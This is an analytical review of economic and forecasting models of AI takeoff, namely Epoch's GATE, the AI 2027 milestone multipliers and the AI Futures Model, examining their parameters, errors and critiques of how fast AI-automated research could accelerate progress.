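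The paper's parameter table gives λ a default of 0.0625 instead of 0.14, which appears to be a mistake. Both the table and the text give the constant θ as 0.0307. θ is the starting growth rate of 0.7 divided by the starting spending to the power λ, which equals 0.0307 if λ is 0.14 but about 0.17 if λ is 0.0625. 0.0625 is the product of the two low-end values, both 0.25, that the text gives for the same estimates. The table lists 0.14 as the bottom of the range, so it probably swaps the default and the lower limit. Using the printed 0.0625 with the printed θ would start software growth at 12% a year instead of 70%.

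Diminishing returns are strong as well. The default φ is 0.32, so a tenfold gain in software efficiency cuts the growth rate to 48% of what it was. The model also slows growth as software approaches its ceiling, which cuts the rate by a further quarter after the same tenfold gain. With constant spending, growth would fall from 70% to 25% a year. Keeping it at 70% would require about 1,500 times the original spending, or $7.5 trillion a year.

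### Where displaced workers go

*GATE* has two settings for displaced workers. By default, they move freely to the remaining tasks. In the other setting, the paper describes them as leaving the workforce, but its equations keep them on their old task alongside the digital workers. This discrepancy hardly matters once digital workers are plentiful.

Suppose that AI can do half of all tasks and that digital workers are practically unlimited. If people can move freely between tasks, every remaining task has twice as many people as before, and output rises to 3.1 times what it would be with no automation, if capital stays the same. If people can't move, output only doubles. Epoch nevertheless expects the choice between these two assumptions to have a modest effect on the path of growth. At 20 to 30% growth a year, output takes about two years to rise from 2 to 3.1 times the original level, so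 immobile workers would delay the gains by roughly that long.

These workers are the world's drivers, accountants and nurses. Their movement affects AI research only by changing how much output the planner can spend, and the low exponent on spending shrinks the effect further. If software research receives a constant fraction of output, progress in this example is 17% faster with free movement and 10% faster without it. Neither setting represents programmers in an AI company who switch to designing experiments.

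### What the simulations predict

In its launch post for *GATE*, Epoch AI reported that automation in the model raises economic growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Investment in computing power could exceed 10% of world output, around 50 times its level when the post was published. Much of it would go into chip factories and data centres before AI produced much of value. Even with cautious assumptions about returns to research, the modelled world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

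Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, examined how growth depends on the share of tasks AI can do. Both had worked on the model and were surprised by how early growth took off. With default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. "Explosive" growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, requires a share of about 50 to 70%. The default simulation also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

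They then made the model's assumptions more conservative. The planner underestimated the benefits of research tenfold, to imitate companies that cannot capture all the value of their discoveries. The planner also assigned a 50% chance to AI never doing more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. With all of these changes, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

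The rapid growth in these simulations comes mainly from the increasing number of digital workers. Producing more chips adds workers directly, as does better software, which makes every existing chip more productive. Faster research contributes less because research speed rises slowly with spending. A jump in output in *GATE* is therefore not evidence of a jump in the progress multiplier.

Investment is the model's least realistic result. The default simulation has the world spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of its output. If the planner underestimates the benefits of research, this figure barely changes, and if the planner is uncertain, it falls only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason actual spending is so much lower. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but also that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. A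 research budget ten times too large would make software progress only 38% too fast. Too much spending on chips would distort the forecast more, although the model partly offsets this by making rapid expansion of chip production very expensive.

In its documentation for the model, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions rather than as its own forecasts. It recommends using the simulations to study broad patterns and warns that some surprising results may come from the solver failing to find the planner's best plan.

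### Golub's review

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it after revisions. He praised it for separating better chips, which have to be bought, from better algorithms, which get more out of every chip already in use. He also welcomed its attention to tasks that hold back the rest of the economy.

He mainly disagreed with the idea that the economy accumulates digital workers as it accumulates machines. A company can start or stop an instance of an AI system whenever it likes. He argued that the economy instead accumulates the chips and ideas that make those instances possible. This matters for research too, because a good algorithm and another server can both add digital workers, but only the algorithm can spread to every laboratory at almost no cost.

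Golub also doubted that ρ should stay constant. An AI system that begins by doing routine work for an experienced person might later manage or replace that person, which would change how easily one kind of work substitutes for another. He thought some of the model's broad conclusions might not hold if ρ changed. New tasks could also appear, which the model doesn't include.

He asked for better evidence that larger models need less computing power for complicated tasks, since companies usually charge more per word for their largest models. A larger model might still be cheaper for a whole task if it solved the problem more directly, but he wanted the paper to show this. He also questioned whether companies do too little AI research, since they miss out on some of its benefits to others but also avoid paying for the risks it creates.

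### Should money or AI labour drive research?

Kokotajlo and Lifland object that *GATE* leaves out the direct feedback in Davidson's model, where more efficient software adds to research labour even if the economy hasn't grown. They think that having the feedback act through spending instead makes takeoff slower, even though *GATE* predicts that advanced AI will arrive slightly sooner.

This choice makes a large difference under the paper's parameters. Suppose AI can do every task and software becomes ten times as efficient, while chips, other capital and the planner's budget shares stay the same. In *GATE*, the number of digital workers rises tenfold and output rises 4.5-fold, so research spending does too. That makes software progress 1.23 times as fast. If the tenfold gain instead went straight into research labour, with the paper's exponent of 0.4, progress would be 2.5 times as fast.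 Diminishing returns then cut both figures to 48% of these values. Leaving the ceiling aside, software progress slows to 0.6 times its old speed when AI acts through spending and accelerates to 1.2 times when it acts through labour.

Potlogea and Ho accept that the model practically excludes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself rapidly without much change in the wider economy. In the model, software efficiency can rise by several powers of ten in a year only if the economy grows by more than about 1,000% that year. The simulations show no such explosion because of how the researchers built the model, so they give no independent reason to think one is unlikely.

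Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider the ceiling on software efficiency far too low. GATE's default is 10,000 times the 2025 level, against 10^12 in Davidson's model. The paper is inconsistent here too, since its text gives 100,000. Two of its three arguments suggest a much higher ceiling. A theoretical minimum for an image classifier suggests that training could need about 10^10 times less compute than a leading system used, and a comparison with human learning suggests about 10^12 times less. The third argument is closer to a cautious forecast than to a limit. Algorithms had improved about 10,000-fold since 2014, and the paper considers another 10,000-fold improvement more likely than not.

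Changing the ceiling makes little difference unless the returns to research are also high. The next table applies the paper's software equation to a laboratory where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips and every gain in efficiency adds research labour. It shows the peak speed of software progress as a multiple of its speed when AI first takes over. Both ceilings are measured from that moment, and the returns are the parameter r from Davidson's model.

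| Returns to research | Ceiling of 10^4 | Ceiling of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 (slows from the start) | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | About 180 |

The paper's default is 1.25, the same as Davidson's main estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland infer a value of about 4 from their own forecasts, partly because they count new abilities as well as savings in compute, so the two numbers measure slightly different things. The calculation also ignores any shortage of computing power for experiments. Even so, it suggests that correcting only the features Kokotajlo and Lifland criticize in *GATE* would not produce the takeoff they expect, and that most of the disagreement is about returns.

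Ege Erdil, who started the *GATE* project, and Matthew Barnett, who also worked on it, defend the emphasis on the wider economy. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, they argue that most of AI's value will come from using it throughout the economy, because research and development explains only about 20% of growth in labour productivity and most of the rest comes from giving workers more capital. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that research may account for a minority of AI's value, but still expect it to produce huge gains in AI's abilities quickly. Both claims can be true, because research's share of ordinary economic growth does not limit how fast AI software could improve.

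Erdil and Barnett's argument about returns is more relevant to takeoff. They think returns to AI research are probably close to or below 1 once the need for experiments and data is included. If returns started above 1, they would soon fall below it, and software efficiency would increase less than tenfold during the acceleration. In that case, putting AI labour directly into the research equation would not cause a lasting acceleration, and *GATE*'s simplification would matter less. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments and data are needed but expect returns to stay well above 1. Existing estimates can't settle this because they mostly measure how much less compute a known task needs each year, and provide little evidence about how hard it is to reach new abilities.

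They also disagree about which work AI will take over first. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI research requires such a wide range of abilities that AI might automate it only after most other work. Until then, AI would help research mainly by making the world richer, much as in *GATE*. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI companies to automate their own research early, because they have strong reasons to do so, the data are easy to obtain and the work requires no physical labour. Anthropic's figures for code written by Claude support this view for coding, which is only part of research. If the other parts are also automated early, a laboratory could automate most of its work while the automated share of work across the economy was still close to its initial 10%, and *GATE* would show no change in how the laboratory did its research.

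## The AI 2027 supplement, which estimates speedups at milestones

In the takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe four AI systems of increasing ability as milestones and estimate how much faster AI software would improve with each. Their progress multipliers are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, and the multiplier rises exponentially between milestones. The supplement does not include the share of research or of the economy that is automated.

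The AI 2027 supplement also estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help and with a fixed supply of chips. Dividing this human-only time by the speedup multiplier gives the calendar time. The forecast begins in March 2027, when the first system arrives in the scenario, and in the median case the last one arrives in April 2028.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
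|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder in AI research, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all of AI research | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far surpass the best human AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far surpass the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – |

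### What the milestones require

A superhuman coder must meet standards for speed and numbers as well as skill. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 AI coders for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Coding here includes building, running and monitoring experiments, but not choosing them or interpreting the results. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standards in every part of the research. These definitions therefore give AI a finite speed that stays the same from one milestone to the next.

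Kokotajlo and Lifland define the two later milestones using differences in ability between people. If a company's best researcher is twice as good as its median one, a superintelligent AI researcher has to be four times as good as the best. Artificial superintelligence has to meet about the same standard in every cognitive task, measured against the whole profession rather than one company.

In the comparison behind the multiplier, the company without AI's help can still experiment on AI systems and train on data they generate, as long as AI does not improve the research process itself. Its staff and chips follow the trends projected for OpenBrain, the leading company in the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose these projections because, if the comparison used a company's actual staff, the company could raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers whose work AI had taken over. The imaginary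 version without AI would then have hardly anyone left.

The supplement has no separate variable for moving people from coding to other work. At the first milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland picture leading scientists directing large teams of AI coders, so their guess at the multiplier includes any benefit from this shift.

### Rebuilding the multiplier of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would become about 100 times as fast. Their guess starts from the factor of 30 in the definition, and the rest comes from having many more coders, all as good as the company's best. Research as a whole would speed up much less.

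To estimate the overall speedup, the AI 2027 supplement lists ways to get more out of scarce computing power when code takes almost no effort to write. The largest gain comes from concentrating chips on the most important project. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because a team's chips sit idle while it writes code. Giving one team all the chips instead of a fifth of them might therefore make it only 1.5 times as fast, but with a superhuman coder preparing each new experiment almost immediately, the team could go about 5 times as fast.

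When code takes little effort to write, smaller experiments also become more attractive, as does research that needs few chips. AI coders can check every experiment for bugs, watch it as it runs and stop it once the answer is clear. They can also write experiments that test several variables at once. However, copies of one system share the same blind spots.

| Effect | Guessed range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
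| Concentrating chips on one project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less wasted computing power | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Shared blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |

These midpoints are geometric means. They multiply to 5.8, which matches the supplement's total (90% range 3.4 to 10). Kokotajlo and Lifland then lower it to 5 because the same method gives an implausibly high figure for the next milestone, although they think a superhuman coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments, which is a reason to go higher. Multiplying the effects also assumes that they don't overlap, but they probably do, since stopping a bad experiment early saves less if the experiment was already small.

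Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 5 if coding takes up 80% of research time and becomes instantaneous, or if it takes up 81% and becomes 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not claim that coding takes up that much time. If it took up half, the speedup would be at most 2. A speedup of 5 would then be possible only if plentiful code could make up for shortages elsewhere.

The CES function shows how much substitution that would take. Suppose coding is half of research, the amount of coding rises 100-fold and everything else stays the same. Research output then rises fivefold if ρ is about −0.28, compared with 3.3-fold at Davidson's value of −0.5. If coding is only 30% of research, a ρ of 0 gives only a fourfold gain, so a fivefold gain would require a positive ρ. The estimate of 5 therefore depends on coding being a large part of research or on code being a good substitute for other inputs.

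### Rebuilding the multiplier of 25

A superhuman AI researcher also chooses experiments and interprets them. To estimate its effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine changing an ordinary company one step at a time. They begin with the thirtyfold increase in everyone's speed, which cuts computing power per hour of thought by the same factor.

Two informal polls suggest how much that shortage would matter. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the computing power would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered a similar question on Slack, and their median answers were 1.18 times as fast with ten times the computing power and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower the 0.6 to 0.4 because they think research at leading AI companies needs more computing power than the respondents' work.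 They then extend the estimate from a tenth to a thirtieth and get 22% of full speed, which multiplied by 30 is about 7.

The supplement's extension contains an error. Its formula, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), equals 0.26, so progress under a constant power law is 7.8 times as fast. The choice of 0.4 matters more than this error, because the same formula with the respondents' figure of 0.6 gives a speedup of 14 times.

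The power law's exponent may also not be constant. The Slack respondents estimated that ten times the computing power would raise the speed of research by 18%. With a constant exponent, a tenth of the computing power would lower it by 15%, but their median answer was a 40% drop. Computing power seems to matter more as it gets scarcer, so going from a tenth to a thirtieth could slow research more than the formula implies. The true result could easily be below 7.8, though six answers are too few to tell by how much. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 because AI can work around the clock, but Kokotajlo would not.

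To estimate the factor of 3 from having 30 times as many workers, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the extra workers could do while chips remained scarce, such as checking experiments more carefully and working on theory. Their range for this factor is 1.5 to 6.

The next step estimates the speedup from making everyone as good as the company's best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare a company staffed entirely by its best people with one staffed entirely by median people. The median answer was that the first would progress 6.25 times as fast. Real companies already employ some of their best people, so they count only half of that improvement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a speedup factor of 2.5.

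Multiplying 7, 3 and 2.5 gives 52.5. The last step adjusts for the loss of diversity when all the workers are copies of much the same system. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by between about 0.25 and 0.95. The adjustment cuts 52.5 by about half, to 26, which they round to 25.

### What the estimates imply about speed and copies

These steps imply separate exponents for speed and number of copies. If 30 times the speed makes progress 7 times as fast, the exponent on speed is log 7 / log 30, or 0.57. The corrected figure of 7.8 would make it 0.60. The exponent on the number of copies is only 0.32.

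Together, the two changes multiply labour by 900 and progress by 21. A model that used one exponent for all labour would need an exponent of 0.45 to match this. Davidson's best guess of two-thirds would multiply progress by 93, although his model also limits research through other terms.

The speedup also depends heavily on whether AI supplies the labour as faster work or as more copies. With these exponents, progress would be 49 times as fast if all 900 units came as speed, but only 9 times as fast if they all came as copies. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Kokotajlo and Lifland think their survey data are too weak to extrapolate even to a hundredfold increase in speed.

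### How well the evidence supports 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the second multiplier in two other ways. One repeats the method that produced the 5 but includes more effects, such as better choice of experiments. It gives 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. They rejected this result because it "feels too high".

The other method starts with a 2024 survey that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the resulting speedup in AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20, with an average of 5 on a logarithmic scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the 5 because about half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the copies would not accelerate. They then multiply by 2.5 to account for better researchers and get 24.

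The agreement between 24 and 26, which the AI 2027 supplement calls surprising, is weaker evidence than it looks. Both calculations use a factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. Without that factor, speed and copies give 21 in one calculation and 10 in the other. The totals agree because only the calculation that gives 21 is then discounted for lost diversity. The five employees were imagining copies of all their different colleagues, so their answer needs that discount too, which would lower the 24 to about 12.

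The rejected 417 also casts some doubt on the 5, since both came from multiplying separate gains. The five employees' estimates of the separate gains multiplied to an average of 14, while their direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged only 5. If multiplying exaggerates the first milestone's speedup in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, the 5.8 falls to between 2.5 and 3.

### From multipliers to calendar time

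Let H be the human-only time between two milestones, and let M₁ and M₂ be their multipliers. If the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each unit of progress, the calendar time is:

time = H / ln(M₂/M₁) · (1/M₁ − 1/M₂)

If H is four years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, crossing the gap takes 0.40 years, or just under five months. At a constant multiplier of 5, it would take 0.8 years.

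| From | To | Human-only time | Time from the formula | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The simulated median for the first gap is lower because the simulation includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that this reduces the median human-only time from 4 to 3.4 years, which the formula converts to 0.34 years.

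The four-year estimate combines several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that the missing research skills need only new training environments, no more expensive than those for coding, which they think people could build in about two years. They give a 30% chance that training the skills would take much more computing power, and another 30% chance that it would require a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far less data. Their median in either case is about five years.

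The AI 2027 supplement gets its estimate of 19 human-only years by assuming that people would need ten years of research to build an AI that matches a company's median researcher, and another five to match its best. Going from the median to the best would therefore increase total research by half, from 10 years' worth to 15. The next gap is twice as large on the supplement's scale, so total research has to grow by half twice more, to about 34 years' worth, which is 19 more than before. If matching the best researcher took another ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60 human-only years, and the calendar time would rise from 0.3 years to 0.94.

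Most of the human-only time comes late, so the forecast depends heavily on the largest multipliers. If the multiplier stayed at 25 after the second milestone, the remaining 114 human-only years of work would take 4.6 years. In the forecast, that work takes less than six months.

The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 also have the least evidence behind them. They depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The eight friends estimated that differences in taste would make a company of its best researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of its median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best person, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A similar calculation for superintelligence gives another factor of 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 8 because they expect diminishing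 returns, which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

The AI 2027 supplement defends going so far beyond human ability by arguing that the best researchers are far ahead of the rest, with no sign of a limit near the top, but it calls this reasoning highly speculative. The multiplier also becomes hard to interpret at this level. If an AI makes discoveries that people could never have made, no number of years of human-only research would match its progress, so the multiplier is infinite.

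The published ranges understate this uncertainty because the simulation varies the human-only times but keeps the multipliers fixed. The 90% range for the second multiplier runs from 8 to 139. At 8, the first gap would take 0.64 years instead of 0.40. If the next multiplier were still ten times the second, at 80, the second gap would take 0.93 years instead of 0.30. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch also expected slower progress, with medians of about 0.55 years for the first gap and 1 year for the second.

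### Can better choices get around Amdahl's law?

To answer the objection from Amdahl's law, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2x. But if the AI chooses much better experiments, progress could more than double.

This works because progress depends on two quantities:

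progress per week = experiments finished per week · average gain per experiment

Suppose a laboratory finishes ten experiments a week, and could finish 20 if choosing them took no time. If the AI chose them instantly and its choices were worth three times as much on average, progress would be six times as fast. Better choices alone would make it three times as fast. Amdahl's law limits only the number of experiments, so the reply is correct, but it leaves open how much more valuable better choices can be.

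Lifland wrote a simulation in early 2024 that helps to examine this. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 experiments with different expected gains. A research team with a taste of 10 looks at 10 experiments at random, while a team with a taste of 100 looks at 100. Each team then picks the experiment with the highest expected gain relative to the staff time it needs.

The benefit of better taste in such a model depends on how much the experiments differ in value. Suppose they all need the same staff time, their values follow a lognormal distribution, and one in six is at least 2.7 times as valuable as the median. The best of ten is then typically worth about 4.5 times the median, the best of 100 about 12 times and the best of 1,000 about 24 times. Having 100 times as many experiments to choose from, 1,000 instead of ten, therefore makes the best one typically only about 5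 times as valuable. If the values differ half as much on a logarithmic scale, the best of 1,000 is typically worth only 5 times the median.

Some delays remain however well AI chooses experiments. In Lifland's simulation, AI speeds up design, programming and analysis, but experiments take just as long to run, and each team can run only three at once. Very high multipliers would therefore require experiments far more valuable than the ones people choose, and an AI that could recognize them in advance. Kokotajlo and Lifland think perfect choice could be worth at least 1,000 times as much as the best human choice, but they have no direct measurements above the human range.

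*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises a different problem with the reply. Research at an AI company also includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and choosing better experiments cannot make up for delays in all of these. The essay also argues that AIs will probably become good at choosing experiments well after they become good at running them. If so, better choices cannot explain much of the speedup at the first milestone.

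A follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdraws part of this objection, accepting the reply that the milestones already cover AI's weakest research skill. Under that definition, no human task can limit progress once a superhuman AI researcher arrives, although experiments still need chips and time. But the broader definition also makes the milestone harder to reach, which is a reason to raise the human-only times. The follow-up still doubts that AI could achieve such large speedups with roughly fixed supplies of chips, outside data and human experts.

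Lifland replied that he expects AI's abilities to be less uneven than the essay suggests. Coding projects that last for months have vague goals and few clear checks along the way, much like other research, so an AI that had mastered them might be close to mastering the rest. This would support a short gap between the first two milestones, but it would also make the superhuman coder a harder milestone to reach than its name implies.

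### Speedups before the superhuman coder

The takeoff supplement assumes that the superhuman coder has already arrived. Its companion, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when that will happen. The forecast includes a speedup multiplier from AI that starts at about 1.1 and rises exponentially to its value when the superhuman coder arrives.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal extended this rule back to 2022 and got a speedup multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. Jurkovic himself estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. For the rule to give a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start of the forecast, the multiplier at the superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17. From this, titotal concluded that the rule was wrong, not that superhuman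 coders would be of little use.

A correction that Lifland and Jurkovic added in December 2025 supports the criticism. They had meant only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, so that the multiplier could never fall below 1, but a bug made the code apply the growth to the whole multiplier. In their example, which goes from 1.1 to 8.5, the multiplier halfway through should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug moved the median arrival of the superhuman coder by about nine months.

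The effect is clearest for software progress alone. With the multipliers in that example, work that would take people two years takes 9 months under the mistaken rule and almost 13 under the intended one. The correction makes little difference after the superhuman coder milestone, because subtracting 1 hardly matters when the multiplier is already large. Between multipliers of 5 and 25, it changes the calendar time from 0.40 years to 0.41.

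In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast interview, Lifland described another mistake. The timelines forecast treated a multiplier of 2 as software improving twice as fast as it had in 2024. But the multiplier compares research with and without AI at the same moment, and by the time it reaches 2, the easier ideas may be gone. Software could therefore improve less than twice as fast as in 2024. He said these errors made the forecast overstate AI's effect on research before the superhuman coder.

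He thought the takeoff supplement avoided the second mistake. Its human-only times begin at each milestone, so they already include the greater difficulty of the remaining research and can properly be divided by the multiplier. He considered the human-only times the weakest part of the method, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them.

Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which led to changes in the model, but that the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. He still considered a takeoff within a year plausible, but his median estimate for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence had lengthened to about two years. He gave roughly a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. The estimate is longer partly because the successor model counts coding as automated once AI can replace a company's human coders,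 without requiring 30 times their speed and numbers.

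## The AI Futures Model and its 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecasts relied on guesses about whole milestones. In December 2025, the organisation's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced those guesses with equations for the research process itself. The model calculates how much coding people and AI get done, how many experiments the company can run, and how well it chooses them. It derives the progress multiplier from these results.

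The AI Futures Model also combined two forecasts that had used different assumptions. The *AI 2027* timelines forecast left out experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test research ideas, and the takeoff forecast held the supply of chips constant. The new model uses one set of equations for both timelines and takeoff, and includes growth in chips and staff. Its structure resembles that of Davidson's model, but it uses benchmark trends instead of comparisons with the human brain to estimate how capable AI must become.

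A simulation passes through three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can use 5% of a company's computing power to get as much coding done alone as the company's human coders would without AI. The second ends when AI can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's best researcher, using another 1% of the computing power. In the third, AI does all the research, and the simulation follows its progress to superintelligence and beyond.

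### From automated tasks to coding labour

As in Davidson's model, effective compute, E, measures how capable AI is. Each coding task has a threshold, and AI can do the task once E passes it. The automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve:

f = 1.05 / (1 + (E₀/E)^v), up to a maximum of 1

E₀ is the level at which the curve reaches half its height, and v sets how steeply it rises. The developers choose the curve to match their estimate of how much AI already helps coders and to reach 100% when the automated coder arrives.

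AI does not immediately become good at a task when it passes the threshold. The amount of work on each task is:

work on a task = human coders on it + η · chips running AI on it

Here η is the amount of human coding that one chip replaces. It is zero below the threshold, starts at a modest value there, and then rises as a power of E. The work on all the tasks combines in a CES function, and a parallelization exponent of 0.5 discounts the result:

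coding labour = (average over all tasks of work^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

serial coding labour = (coding labour)^0.5

With a ρ of −2, extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another much less than it does with Davidson's −0.5. If AI could do unlimited amounts of 90% of coding tasks and people moved to the remaining 10%, coding labour would rise 32-fold, compared with 1,000-fold under Davidson's value.

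### Experiment compute and research taste

Coding is useful to researchers mainly because it lets them run experiments, which also need chips. A second CES function combines the two:

experiment throughput = (α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · W^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

W is serial coding labour, and K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, which allows for diminishing returns to chips. Research taste then multiplies the throughput, and software efficiency, S, improves accordingly:

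research effort = research taste · experiment throughput

rate of change of S = S^(1 − β) · research effort

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Multiplying S by the computing power of the training run gives the new value of E, which determines how much coding AI can do next.

The AI Futures Project has data for only some of its model's parameters and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The values in the throughput formula come from estimates of how research would change if a company had much less computing power or unlimited coding labour. Lifland told AXRP that the developers set β by starting the simulation in the 2010s and looking for a value that fits the progress since then. With his median parameters, β is 0.315, almost the same as the corresponding exponent in *GATE*.

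The figures for research taste come mostly from surveys. The model assigns a taste of 1 to the median researcher at an AI company and 3.7 to the best, at the 99.9th percentile, so the best researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median one. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. The developers based this rate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

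### From partly automated coding to a multiplier

Suppose AI can do 80% of coding tasks and does ten times as much work on each as people used to. All the human coders move to the other 20%, so each of those tasks has five times as many people as before. Coding labour, as a multiple of its level without AI, is then:

(0.8 · 10^−2 + 0.2 · 5^−2)^(−1/2) = 7.9

The square root reduces this to 2.8. The next step needs a value for α. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would make progress about 15 times as fast in the model, which implies an α of roughly 0.66. With experiment compute unchanged, throughput becomes:

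(0.66 + 0.34 · 2.8^−0.155)^(−1/0.155) = 1.4

Nearly eight times as much coding therefore makes research only 1.4 times as fast. Doubling experiment compute without AI coders would make it 1.34 times as fast.

AI may also have some research taste by this point. In the model, researchers whose taste is worse than the AI's use its judgement instead of their own, and the company's taste is the average across all its researchers. If the AI matches the median researcher, the average rises by 12%, and the progress multiplier goes from 1.4 to about 1.6. An AI that matched the best researcher would multiply the average by 3.4.

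The next table shows the most that automating different shares of coding could contribute, assuming unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks and no change in research taste or experiment compute.

| Automated share of coding | Coding labour | Serial coding labour | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 11 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 89 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 2.7 |

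These multipliers depend heavily on the limit of 15, which is a guess. The developers' 90% range for it runs from 2 to about 200. In the worked case, the effect of coding is 1.4 with a limit of 15, but it would be 1.1 at the bottom of that range and 1.7 at the top.

As in *GATE*, one fast AI coder counts the same as several slower ones. The square root discounts both speed and number, so a hundredfold gain in coding speed counts as only tenfold. The developers agree that human and AI labour should ideally have different discounts. Kokotajlo also wants to examine sequential steps more closely, because the model assumes that experiment compute will be the main constraint.

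In the model, human coders move between tasks instantly and in whatever way maximises coding labour, but they do not add to research taste. Because taste is an average, former coders who helped choose experiments would raise it only if they chose better than the existing researchers. The model also fixes the fractions of computing power that go to training, experiments and running AI coders, so a company cannot respond to plentiful code by giving more of its chips to experiments.

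### Progress after coding

Once AI can code almost without limit, the number of experiments is limited by chips, and further speedups depend mainly on better taste. The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improving taste alone makes each doubling of the progress multiplier faster than the last.

Whether this happens depends on two numbers. One is β. The other, m, is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Leaving aside any upper limit on taste, each doubling of the multiplier takes this many times as long as the one before:

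2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's median values in December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248. Doubling software efficiency therefore improved taste by 19% but raised the research effort needed to keep software growing at the same rate by 24%. Because the required effort rose more than taste improved, each doubling of the multiplier took 1.2 times as long as the last. In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last.

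Doublings became faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. A growing supply of chips can also produce a fairly quick takeoff without a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Project found a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three.

Lifland raised the model's figures to 30% and 60% in his own estimates because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The model also does not account for the possibility that companies with abundant AI labour might choose research that needs fewer chips.

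### Why full coding automation moved three to five years later

With median parameters, the older timelines model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how METR's time horizon was assumed to grow. The time horizon is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given success rate. The model gave the earlier date if each doubling of the time horizon needed less additional effective compute than the last, and the later date if each doubling needed the same amount. The new model predicts December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the gap of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

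| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Experiment compute as a separate input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
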